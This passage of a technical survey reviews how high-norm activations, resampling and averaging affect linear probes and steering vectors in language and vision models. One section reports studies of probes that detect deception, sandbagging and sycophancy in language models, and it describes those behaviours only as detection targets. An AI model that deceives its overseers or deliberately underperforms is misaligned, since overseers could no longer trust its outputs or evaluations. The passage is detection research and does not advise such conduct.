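The example is missing from about 37% of the samples, appears once in another 37% and appears at least twice in the other 26%. If each sample has only n/5 draws, the example appears in 18% of them, but those samples give it five times the weight in a class average.

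In the hundred-point example, one of the 50 positives lies at (1, 100) and turns the mean difference by 45 degrees. The table shows the error that remains after many resampled fits, for three ways of combining them.

| Samples from each class | Fits with the long example | Average of unscaled vectors | Average of unit vectors | Geometric median of unit vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 draws with replacement | 64% | 45° | 34° | 45° |
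| 9 of 50, without replacement | 18% | 45° | 12° | 0° |
| Five disjoint blocks of 10 | 20% | 45° | 13° | 0° |

Scaling each fit to unit length before averaging helps because a fit with a huge mean difference then counts no more than any other. It helps most when few fits contain the long example. If that example is at (−100, 0) instead, the unscaled average over the five blocks points the wrong way, but the average of unit vectors points the right way because the example affects only one block.

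Logistic probes that separate their training data show a similar pattern. A positive example at (−100, 1) turns the maximum-margin direction by 89.4 degrees whenever a sample contains it. The average direction over bootstrap samples is still about 60 degrees off, but the error falls to about 12 degrees when 18% of the samples contain the example.

### Disjoint blocks and the geometric median

The median of means, described earlier for class averages, also works for probes. One fits a probe to each disjoint block of data, scales its direction to unit length, and takes the median of the directions. Each example affects only one direction, so the median is robust as long as fewer than half of the blocks are contaminated. Full bootstrap samples don't give this protection, because any given example appears in most of them.

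A standard bound makes the protection precise. If a share α of the directions is bad and the rest lie within a distance r of the correct one, the geometric median lies within

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}}\;r$$

of it. This is 1.01r with 10% bad blocks and 1.34r with 40%, and it grows without limit as α approaches one half.

In the worst case, b high-norm examples contaminate b different blocks, so using 2b + 1 blocks guarantees that most are clean. With random assignment to k blocks, the contaminated share is about 1 − e^(−b/k), which falls below half once k exceeds 1.44b. The guarantee requires 21 blocks of about 48 examples each for ten high-norm examples among 1,000, and 201 blocks of about ten examples each for the 100 start-token copies among 2,000 examples discussed earlier. For a large group of near-identical activations, trimming by norm is simpler.

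This arithmetic may also explain why the median of means did little to improve Anderson and colleagues' corrupted steering vectors. At 10% corruption, about 65% of blocks would contain a bad example even if each block held only ten examples.

Small blocks have another drawback, which does not appear in the two-dimensional example. In many dimensions, directions fitted to small blocks differ widely from one another, so r is large. If the directions from the clean blocks have an average pairwise cosine of 0.5, and 20% of the blocks share a bad direction perpendicular to the concept, the average of the unit vectors turns by about 19 degrees and the geometric median still turns by about 14.

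### A thousand probes per concept

In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied repeated fitting on a large scale. Their method, the Gaussian Concept Subspace, represents a concept as a distribution of directions instead of a single one. They studied 16 concepts, such as birds, towns and motor races, in two Llama 2 chat models and Gemma 7B. For each concept, they used GPT-4o to generate 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative descriptions.

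They drew 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives with replacement, fitted a ridge-penalized logistic probe to the last-token activations, and repeated this 1,000 times. Any given description therefore appears in about 18% of the fits. They then computed each coordinate's mean and variance across the 1,000 directions and drew new vectors from a Gaussian with those values, usually within one standard deviation of the mean.

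For the concept "bird", the fitted directions had cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9 with one another. This is fairly strong evidence of stability, because two samples share less than a fifth of their examples. The vectors drawn from the Gaussian had higher similarities, above 0.93, but this follows from how Zhao and colleagues drew them. If the fitted directions have an average similarity of 0.85 and every coordinate stays within one standard deviation of the mean, the drawn vectors must have an average similarity of about 0.95.

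The drawn vectors classified the descriptions about as accurately as the fitted probes, and sometimes more accurately. However, Zhao and colleagues tested each fitted probe only on descriptions outside its own sample, but tested the drawn vectors on all 10,000. Almost every one of those descriptions was in the samples used to fit about 180 of the underlying probes, so this comparison favors the drawn vectors.

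In the steering test, Zhao and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B to write angry movie reviews while they pushed its activations in a "joyful" direction. GPT-4o rated the results for joyfulness and for repetition or disorder. For the Gaussian method, they steered with the average of the vectors drawn within a given range. The table gives the highest joyfulness rating at any of nine steering strengths, and each rating's average over all nine.

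| Direction | Highest joyfulness | Average joyfulness | Average disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.80 | 1.33 | 5.07 |
| Gaussian, within 1 standard deviation | 2.98 | 1.76 | 4.82 |
| Gaussian, within 2 standard deviations | 2.63 | 1.92 | 5.32 |
| Gaussian, within 5 standard deviations | 2.46 | 1.69 | 4.81 |
| One probe fitted to all the data | 3.02 | 2.01 | 5.22 |

A single probe fitted to all the data steered at least as strongly as the averaged direction, with slightly more disordered text. Zhao and colleagues consider the averaged direction more robust, but the differences between the Gaussian rows suggest that the ratings are noisy. Every range is centered on the same mean, so if each row averages many draws, the three Gaussian directions should be almost identical, yet their highest ratings differ by half a point. The mean difference did worse by more than half a point.

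None of these tests examined high-norm inputs. The probes read only the last token of each description, where massive activations are usually rare.

### Tuned penalties compared with averaged probes

Gao and colleagues showed in their RAPTOR experiments that a tuned ridge penalty can stabilize a probe without any averaging. They also tested the Gaussian Concept Subspace. The accuracies in the table cover all six of their models. The stability scores cover three of the models, with 768 layers in total across the six datasets. For each layer, they refit the probe 20 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the data.

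| Method | Median of layer-average stability | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe, fixed weak penalty | 0.81 | 83.6% |
| Logistic probe, tuned penalty | 0.90 | 86.6% |
| Gaussian Concept Subspace | 0.95 | 84.9% |
| Mean difference | 0.99 | 82.7% |

The two averaging methods were more stable than the tuned probe but less accurate, the Gaussian method by 1.75 percentage points and the mean difference by 3.96. On a dataset of factual statements, the tuned probe still outperformed the Gaussian method when Gao and colleagues kept all statements about each subject together in either the training set or the test set.

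Part of the gap to the mean difference may come from the decision threshold. Gao and colleagues fixed the threshold for the mean difference halfway between the class means, whereas logistic regression fits an offset. The Gaussian method falls between the tuned probe and the mean difference on both measures, possibly because a probe fitted to a small sample has too little data to learn how the activations vary and so behaves more like a mean difference.

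The stability scores look better than they are, because any two refits have about 80% of their examples in common. For an estimator that behaves like an average, two refits would have a cosine similarity of about 0.80 even if the classes did not differ at all. Under the same assumption, a score s corresponds to an agreement of

$$5-\frac{4}{s}$$

between fits on two entirely separate datasets of the original size. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.96, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.79, and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.56. The conversion is only a rough guide for logistic probes, whose scores can fall below 0.80. Several did so in Gemma with the fixed penalty.

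Tuning helped Gemma most, raising its average stability over the six datasets from 0.74 to 0.85. Aparin and Gaintseva found unusually uneven last-token norms in a later Gemma model, which might be related, but Gao and colleagues did not examine norms. Their search keeps the strongest penalty when several give the same validation accuracy. This favors stable directions but also increases the influence of high-norm inputs, as in the hundred-point example.

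Gao and colleagues also steered a model toward more positive or negative reviews. Another language model rated the strength of the intended sentiment on a scale from 1 to 10, giving average scores of 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with the Gaussian direction and 2.88 with the tuned probe's direction. The Gaussian direction was more stable but had a weaker effect. This difference may not be due to direction alone, because the rule for setting the steering strength depends on the length of each probe's weight vector.

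### More reference examples or more runs

In image models, researchers often fit a direction, called a concept activation vector, by separating a few examples of a concept, such as striped textures, from random images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how this vector varies with the random sample. They kept the concept examples fixed and let the number of random examples, N, grow. For ridge-penalized logistic regression, they proved that the weights become approximately normally distributed around a limit, with variance proportional to 1/N.

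They checked this on models of images, tables, text and image–text pairs, with N between 10 and 300. At each N they fitted 50 directions, summed the variances of all coordinates, and described the results with a curve of the form a/N + b. The table gives two cases, with the value at N = 300 calculated from the curve. Hinge loss is the loss used in support vector machines.

| Estimator | ResNet-50, an image model | At N = 300 | BERT, a text model | At N = 300 |
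|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.13 | 4.02/N + 0.121 | 0.13 |
| Hinge loss | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.50 | 2.69/N + 0.215 | 0.22 |
| Mean difference | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.03 | 2.42/N + 0.000 | 0.01 |

The mean difference follows the 1/N rule closely. For the two trained classifiers, most of the variance at N = 300 comes from the constant b, which the theorem does not predict. Wenkmann and Garreau note that some settings converge more slowly because the theory describes the limit of very large N. In the range they tested, extra random examples stabilized trained probes less than the 1/N rule suggests.

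The theorem also needs the random activations z to have light tails. For every weight vector w, the expectation

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z\rVert^2 e^{2w\cdot z}\right]$$

must be finite. The exponential comes from the growing imbalance between the classes. As N increases, the fitted offset falls, and the factor that multiplies a random example in the gradient becomes approximately proportional to e^(w·z)/N. A random example with a high score therefore has exponentially more influence than one with a low score, until its factor gets close to 1.

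Wenkmann and Garreau point out that bounded activations meet this condition, and massive activations are bounded too. But the expectation can be finite and still enormous. If one random example in 1,000 has 20 times the usual norm and a score 5 points above the rest, it contributes about 8,800 times as much to the expectation as the other 999 combined. The 1/N rule would still hold eventually, but possibly only for far more random examples than anyone uses. For the mean difference, the same rare example increases the variance by just 40%, because that estimator has no exponential factor.

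Averaging over runs helped with a different quantity, the TCAV score. This is the share of a class's inputs for which a small step along the concept direction raises the model's output for that class. Its variance often stops falling as N grows, because the step raises the output for borderline inputs in some runs but not in others. Averaging the scores of s independent runs makes the variance fall as 1/s. For a stable direction, Wenkmann and Garreau instead recommend a single mean difference with as many random examples as the budget allows.

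Both this theorem and the main experiments keep the concept examples fixed. A high-norm concept example is therefore in every fit, so it can shift all the directions in the same way without adding to the measured variance.

The same limitation applies to *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025), which compared mean-based directions with support vector machines on image models. It paired each set of 60 concept images with 30 different sets of 60 random images. Across those 30 fits, average similarity was 0.60 to 0.83 for the mean-based directions and 0.22 to 0.45 for the support vector machines. The two methods' accuracies were within about three points of each other. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the higher similarity partly to the fixed concept images. If the concept and random images vary equally, reusing the concept images would by itself give mean differences a similarity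 of 0.5, even if the concept had no effect on the activations.

The two methods also agreed with each other (average similarity 0.81 to 0.90), much more than support vector machines fitted with different random images did. This is probably because both methods used the same images and so made similar errors. Agreement between two estimators on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that either direction is right.

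### Averaging over balanced subsets

Averaging is also common in the last-layer retraining described earlier, which *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced. Researchers usually fit the last layer ten times, each time on a different random balanced subset, and average the weights.

Some examples appear in more of the ten subsets than others, because each subset includes the whole smallest group and a random selection from the others. In the CelebA experiment, each subset has 92 images per group, drawn from about 9,900 images in total. Each image of a blond man is in practically all ten fits. An image from another group has, on average, a 3% chance of being in any one fit and about a 25% chance of being in at least one.

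Averaging therefore reduces the influence of a high-norm image from a large group, but not of one from the smallest group. A single image also matters most in the smallest group, which has only 92 images. A researcher using this method could check the norms in that group first, or clip them before fitting.

Fitting on more subsets can't correct a problem in the activations themselves either. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) analyzes last-layer retraining for a simple linear network with unlimited data. If the features that determine the label are less noisy than the misleading ones, the retrained layer can come close to the lowest possible error. If they are noisier, the network relies too much on the misleading features during its original training, and retraining the last layer can't fully undo this. Averaging over subsets wouldn't help, because with unlimited data there is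 no sampling error to remove.

### Stable and wrong

When each refit leaves out a random 20% of the data, two refits both include a given example 64% of the time and both omit it 4% of the time. In those 68% of comparisons, the example's presence or absence doesn't make the two directions differ, however large its effect is.

With the long example at (1, 100), the mean difference is about 51 degrees off in the refits that contain it and exactly right in the others. The average cosine similarity is 0.88, close to the median that Gao and colleagues report for tuned probes. That score would look reassuring even though four out of five refits are badly wrong. Smaller samples make a single outlier easier to notice. If each fit has an 18% chance of containing it, the score drops to 0.76, and most fits are correct.

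Several similar outliers are harder to detect than one. Ten positives at (1, 10) turn the mean difference by the same 45 degrees as one at (1, 100), but every refit keeps about eight of them, so the stability score is about 0.99. Start tokens with massive activations would have this effect, since the training set contains many near-copies of them.

A reversal can also go undetected because Gao and colleagues average the absolute value of the cosine, which counts opposite directions as identical. With a positive example at (−100, 0), the mean difference points the wrong way in the 80% of refits that contain it and the right way in the rest. The score is still a perfect 1, although the average signed cosine is 0.36.

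Removing the highest-norm examples on purpose is a sharper test than removing examples at random. None of these resampling studies appears to have tried it, but it takes only a few extra fits:

1. Measure each activation's distance from a robust center, such as the geometric median, and remove the most distant 1%. If the next examples are near-copies of those removed, remove them too.
2. Refit the probe with the same penalty and the same scaling of the coordinates, so that neither can account for a change in direction.
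3. Compute the signed cosine similarity between the old and new directions.
4. Repeat the comparison many times after removing the same number of random examples from each class.

In the hundred-point example, removing the long positive at (1, 100) gives a mean difference with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the original, while removing any other point gives more than 0.999. A gap like this shows that the high-norm points largely determine the direction, but not that they are wrong. In DINOv2, the high-norm patches contained more information about the whole image than ordinary patches, so a probe for an image-level label could get worse without them.

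## Tests of transfer to new data and of effects on model behavior

A concept direction that no longer depends on a few large-norm examples may still fail on new data. A direct test would fit an ordinary probe and a robust, clipped, trimmed or norm-weighted one on the same examples, then score both on a dataset from another source. No published study appears to have done this. Aparin and Gaintseva found that unit normalization hardly changes a probe's accuracy, but they made that comparison within each dataset. The evidence on transfer is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from experiments that changed the features, the number of probes or the training prompts without examining norms.

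### The closest experiments

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, tested whether rescaling a probe's inputs makes it rely less on misleading cues. Whitening gives every principal component a variance of 1. If component k originally has variance sₖ², and vₖ is the probe's weight on it after rescaling, the ridge penalty on the original weights equals

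$$\lambda\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{s_k^2}.$$

A component with 100 times the variance of another incurs a hundredth of the penalty for the same effect on the scores. An ordinary probe therefore relies more on a misleading cue if that cue varies a lot, as the background of a bird photograph may. Whitening removes this bias toward high-variance cues.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points compared with raw activations and by 23.6 points compared with standardized ones. Standardizing each coordinate was about 10 points worse than using raw activations, although it can help when one coordinate dominates. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the misleading cue is a negation word. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that the task may require using negation.

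These test sets come from the same sources as the training sets, so they measure reliance on a known cue more than transfer. Whitening is also a poor defense against long examples. Holstege and colleagues show that the maximum-margin probe on whitened data minimizes the sum of squared margins while keeping every margin at 1 or more. Like least squares, it penalizes a long example for having a large margin. In the hundred-point example with the last point at (50, 50), the ordinary maximum-margin direction is exactly right, but whitening turns it by 44 degrees. Clipping that point to norm 2 before whitening reduces the error to 16 degrees, and trimming it removes the error. (The turn would be smaller if the ordinary points also varied along the second coordinate.)

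In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), dividing both activations and directions by their norms improved a detector of harmful prompts. The average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by 1.8 points in a Llama and an OLMo model and by 2.3 in a Mistral model. The detector compares projections from different layers, where norms can differ greatly. The gain probably came from making these projections comparable, and it is not evidence that training examples with large norms had distorted the directions.

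*Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models* (2025) tests a related estimator that combines robustness with a search for coefficients that hold across several data sources. The simulations used ten features and included one bad source, whose inputs in one case came from a very heavy-tailed distribution. The robust version had the lowest estimation error apart from an oracle. An entire source was bad in these simulations, which is a different problem from a few activations with very large norms within one source.

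### Deception probes on selected components

The most informative study of transfer is *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026). Yoo and Skapars trained logistic probes on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered honestly or deceptively. They tested the probes on three other datasets, two about insider trading (Report and Confirm) and one about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The probes' inputs were activations from layer 15, averaged over the model's response and standardized.

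Probes that used all coordinates reached an AUROC of 0.874 on Confirm, which left little room for improvement, but they did worse on the other two datasets. Yoo and Skapars then restricted the inputs to some of the training data's 100 leading principal components and refitted the probe on the same role-playing examples.

| Inputs to the probe | Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
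| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen using labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row is an upper bound, because a search picked the roughly 15 components that most improved the score on the new dataset. The middle row uses no data from the new datasets. A language model read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring training examples for each component and rated how well the contrast between them would generalize. The 19 components with the top rating in two runs closed 78% of the gap between the first and last rows on Report and 25% on Sandbagging.

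The information needed for transfer was therefore available, but the ordinary probe put its weight on other features. Ranking the components by that probe's weights gave no improvement over using all coordinates. Ranking them by variance did far worse than the search on the two harder datasets, so using fewer components isn't enough.

Norm control would not make this selection, because clipping multiplies a whole activation by one number and leaves the ratio between a surface cue and the deception signal unchanged. If most of the training examples contain the cue, the probe can still use it. Yoo and Skapars averaged over the response, which leaves out the start token, where most of Llama's massive activations occur. Transfer was still poor, though they did not measure norms.

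Examples with very large norms could affect the components. An activation with 20 times the norm of the rest contributes as much variance as 400 ordinary ones and can determine a leading component almost alone. It would then be among the few examples given to the language model, so it makes sense to check norms before computing the components.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) chose components without using the probe's training data. They had a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answer questions as 16 characters, including a spin doctor, a whistleblower and a fact checker, and averaged the activations for each character. Projecting other datasets onto the three leading components of these averages improved most transfers between deception datasets, but some probes got worse on their own dataset. A similar set of characters helped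 with probes for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users.

The sycophancy test sets have only 22 to 40 examples. With 40 examples split evenly between classes, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single comparison. Projection also removes any spike perpendicular to the three components, so a gain from projection alone doesn't show which fault the projection corrected.

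Some transfer failures are too systematic to blame on a few examples. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on new examples from their own dataset. One of them, trained on a type of lying the paper calls expectation-inverted, scored about 0.28 on five other kinds of true and false statements. Reversing its scores would give 0.72, so the feature it used was related to truth in the opposite way in the new data. A mislabeled input with a very large norm can also reverse a probe, but in the hundred-point example, that also ruined performance on the original data. Probes trained on all the datasets together performed well on every one.

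The format of the training text can be such a feature. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier linear probes and attributes their differences partly to what each probe could learn to separate from its training data. For example, a probe trained on plain factual statements can perform poorly on statements in a chat.

### Large ensembles of unsupervised probes

If every probe in an ensemble relies on the same misleading feature, their average will rely on it too. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles of 128 or 256 directions under such conditions, aiming to find a direction for truth without labels for the task. For each claim, they subtracted the activation after a negative answer such as "False" from the activation after a positive one. The ensembles combined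 either random directions or the leading principal components of these differences.

One version reversed any direction that disagreed with the current ensemble on most examples. Another gave more weight to directions that did well on an easy, labeled dataset of number comparisons.

Canavan and colleagues added distracting features to pairs of answers to math problems. Including a professor's opinion in the prompt, unrelated to which answer was correct, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

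On one dataset of political statements, ensembles of principal components were the only method whose predictions matched the factual labels better than the political ones when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct. On online comments, when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, the ensembles' predictions still tracked toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely.

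Ensembles of probes also didn't overcome class imbalance. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no ensemble exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A single probe trained only on the number comparisons reached 0.87 in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but 0.67 in one with 8 billion.

They also rescaled each direction's scores to equal variance, so that a few directions with widely varying scores could not dominate the sum. This made performance worse on the math problems with the professor's opinion, possibly because the high-variance directions contained more of the useful signal and rescaling amplified noisy ones. The result has limited relevance to norm control, because this rescaling leaves the relative lengths of the examples unchanged. A long example can still receive an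 extreme score from every direction that overlaps with it.

### Agreement among activation differences

Steering tests can show whether one direction works for most examples. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They trained each vector on 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other prompts. On average the vectors had the intended effect, but they moved the answer the wrong way on about a third of the prompts. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors.

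Behaviors were easier to steer when the differences within their training pairs pointed in similar directions. Steering also worked better when the positive and negative activations overlapped less along the steering vector.

Braun's (2025) thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which extends this work, also examined the norms of the differences. Each behavior's norms had a single-peaked distribution, and their spread relative to their mean was about the same whether the behavior was easy or hard to steer. Unequal norms therefore do not explain why some behaviors were harder to steer, but disagreement in direction does separate the easy behaviors from the hard ones. The average norm of a difference was about twice the norm of the steering vector for the easiest behaviors and more than four times for the hardest, because differences that point in different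 directions partly cancel. If all the differences were equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 for the easiest behaviors and below 0.25 for the hardest.

A short derivation shows why robust averaging can't create agreement that the data lack. Let uᵢ be the difference in pair i, scaled to unit length, and let ū be the average of these k vectors. For any unit-length direction s,

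$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}s\cdot u_i=s\cdot\bar u\le\lVert\bar u\rVert .$$

The left side is the average cosine between s and the differences, and no direction can raise it above ‖ū‖. The SAND direction, which averages unit-length differences, reaches this limit. When the differences have similar norms, as in Braun's data, the plain mean difference nearly reaches it too, so a robust average can improve on it only slightly.

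Comparing the mean difference with this limit tests for the influence of long examples and takes little compute. In the hundred-point example with the last point at (1, 100), the mean difference has an average cosine of 0.71 with the paired differences, while the limit is 0.98. Such a large gap means that a few long differences have pulled the vector away from the majority. If both numbers are low, the pairs disagree with each other, and robust averaging can favor the wrong subgroup, as happened when Anderson and colleagues mixed two similar behaviors.

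High agreement doesn't guarantee better steering either. Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt and found that adding instructions or worked examples made the differences agree more. With some of these prompts, the vector from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full data for most behaviors. Vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosines with one another as low as 0.07, yet no kind clearly steered better than the others. One explanation is that the same instruction adds a similar component to every difference, which makes the vector more stable but not more relevant to the behavior.

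Braun and colleagues tested on prompts from the same datasets as the training pairs. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) instead applied steering vectors to 540 newly written questions about nine behaviors, and the vectors made no obvious difference.

### Accurate detection without control

A direction can separate two classes perfectly and still have the wrong effect when added to the model's activations. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it about 50 invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. Linear probes and the mean difference both separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onward. But adding the mean difference made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

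A better estimate of the class means would probably not have helped, because the difference between them was excellent for detection but seems to have been the wrong vector to add.

They also built a refusal direction from the output weights of words such as "No" and "cannot". Its cosine with the mean difference was −0.06. Its cosine with another detection direction, built from words that open cautious answers, was 0.12 and stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. This small positive value may come from the three words that the two directions share. If all the word vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

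Rotating the word-based detection direction 15 degrees toward refusal gave better results. On plausible-sounding invented facts, refusals rose from 13% without steering to 60%, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. But this test did not include the unrotated direction, which had done almost as well in a smaller trial, so it is unclear how much the rotation itself helped.

Output format is a counterexample. The model normally wrapped its JSON answers in code markers. One direction identified this format, and adding it removed the markers from every test answer. This direction, too, came from the output weights, and it was nearly perpendicular to a direction estimated from activations with and without the markers. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle between a detection direction and a control direction doesn't predict whether steering will work, so researchers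 have to test steering on the model's behavior.

### Probe accuracy and linear representation

High probe accuracy doesn't show that a property corresponds to one of the main directions in which a network's activations vary. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) demonstrated this with a small simulated network whose inputs depend on two known quantities. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly, even with random network weights.

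They propose three further tests. The first reverses the probe by predicting the activations from the known quantities, and measures the share of variance explained. In the simulation, this share was about 20% for a wide random network and 99% for a trained one with a penalty on its weights. The second checks whether the quantities account for the leading principal components. The third applies the probe to data in a different style.

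On drawings of people and animals, probes on the vision transformer DINOv3 explained 88% of the variance in the objects' positions, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations. Kutluozen and colleagues then trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on another with the same layout. With activations averaged over patches, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, so the directions transferred partly. In an untrained network, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.23.

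Massive activations can distort the reverse test. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where the first component dominates the variance, a concept unrelated to that component could explain at most 0.13% of the variance, however clearly the other components represented the concept. Kutluozen and colleagues divide the explained share by the largest share possible given the components' variances, but a huge first component brings that maximum close to 1, so dividing by it wouldn't help. Researchers who use this test on language models should first exclude the spiking tokens.

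### Telling long examples from a shared cue

A few examples with very large norms can produce the same wrong direction as a misleading cue shared by most examples. Suppose one dataset is the hundred points with the last one at (1, 100), and another has 50 positives at (1, 1) and 50 negatives at (−1, −1). The first axis encodes the concept, but both mean differences lie 45 degrees from it. In new data, the first coordinate is still 1 or −1 according to the label, while the second is 2 or −2 at random. Both directions then have an AUROC of 0.75.

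Removing the example with the largest norm and refitting distinguishes the two cases. In the first dataset, the direction turns by 45 degrees and its AUROC rises to 1. In the second, all the examples have the same norm, and removing any one of them changes neither the direction nor the AUROC. Logistic regression and the maximum-margin classifier also give directions 45 degrees away from the concept in the second dataset, so switching between these estimators would not help.

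The same check works on real activations. It involves refitting the probe without the highest-norm examples, as described for resampled fits, and scoring both the original and refitted probes on data from another source.

| Direction after refitting | Transfer after refitting | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Improves | A few long examples had distorted the probe |
| Turns | Gets worse | The long examples were informative |
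| Turns | Stays the same | Both directions work about equally well on the new data |
| Hardly changes | Stays poor | A shared cue, or another fault that does not depend on the longest examples |

As before, the baseline for both changes comes from refitting the probe without randomly chosen examples. Scores on the new data also vary by chance, so it helps to resample the test examples and compute the difference between the two probes each time. Using several new datasets is safer, because a cue can happen to work in one of them. If the last row applies, a robust loss is less promising than choosing components or adding training data in which the cue and the label disagree.

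This check can miss a norm problem when activations are averaged over tokens. If the average includes the start token and one class has shorter texts, that token's massive activation becomes a cue shared across the inputs, so removing the longest vectors does not eliminate it. The researcher should therefore exclude the start token before averaging and running the check.
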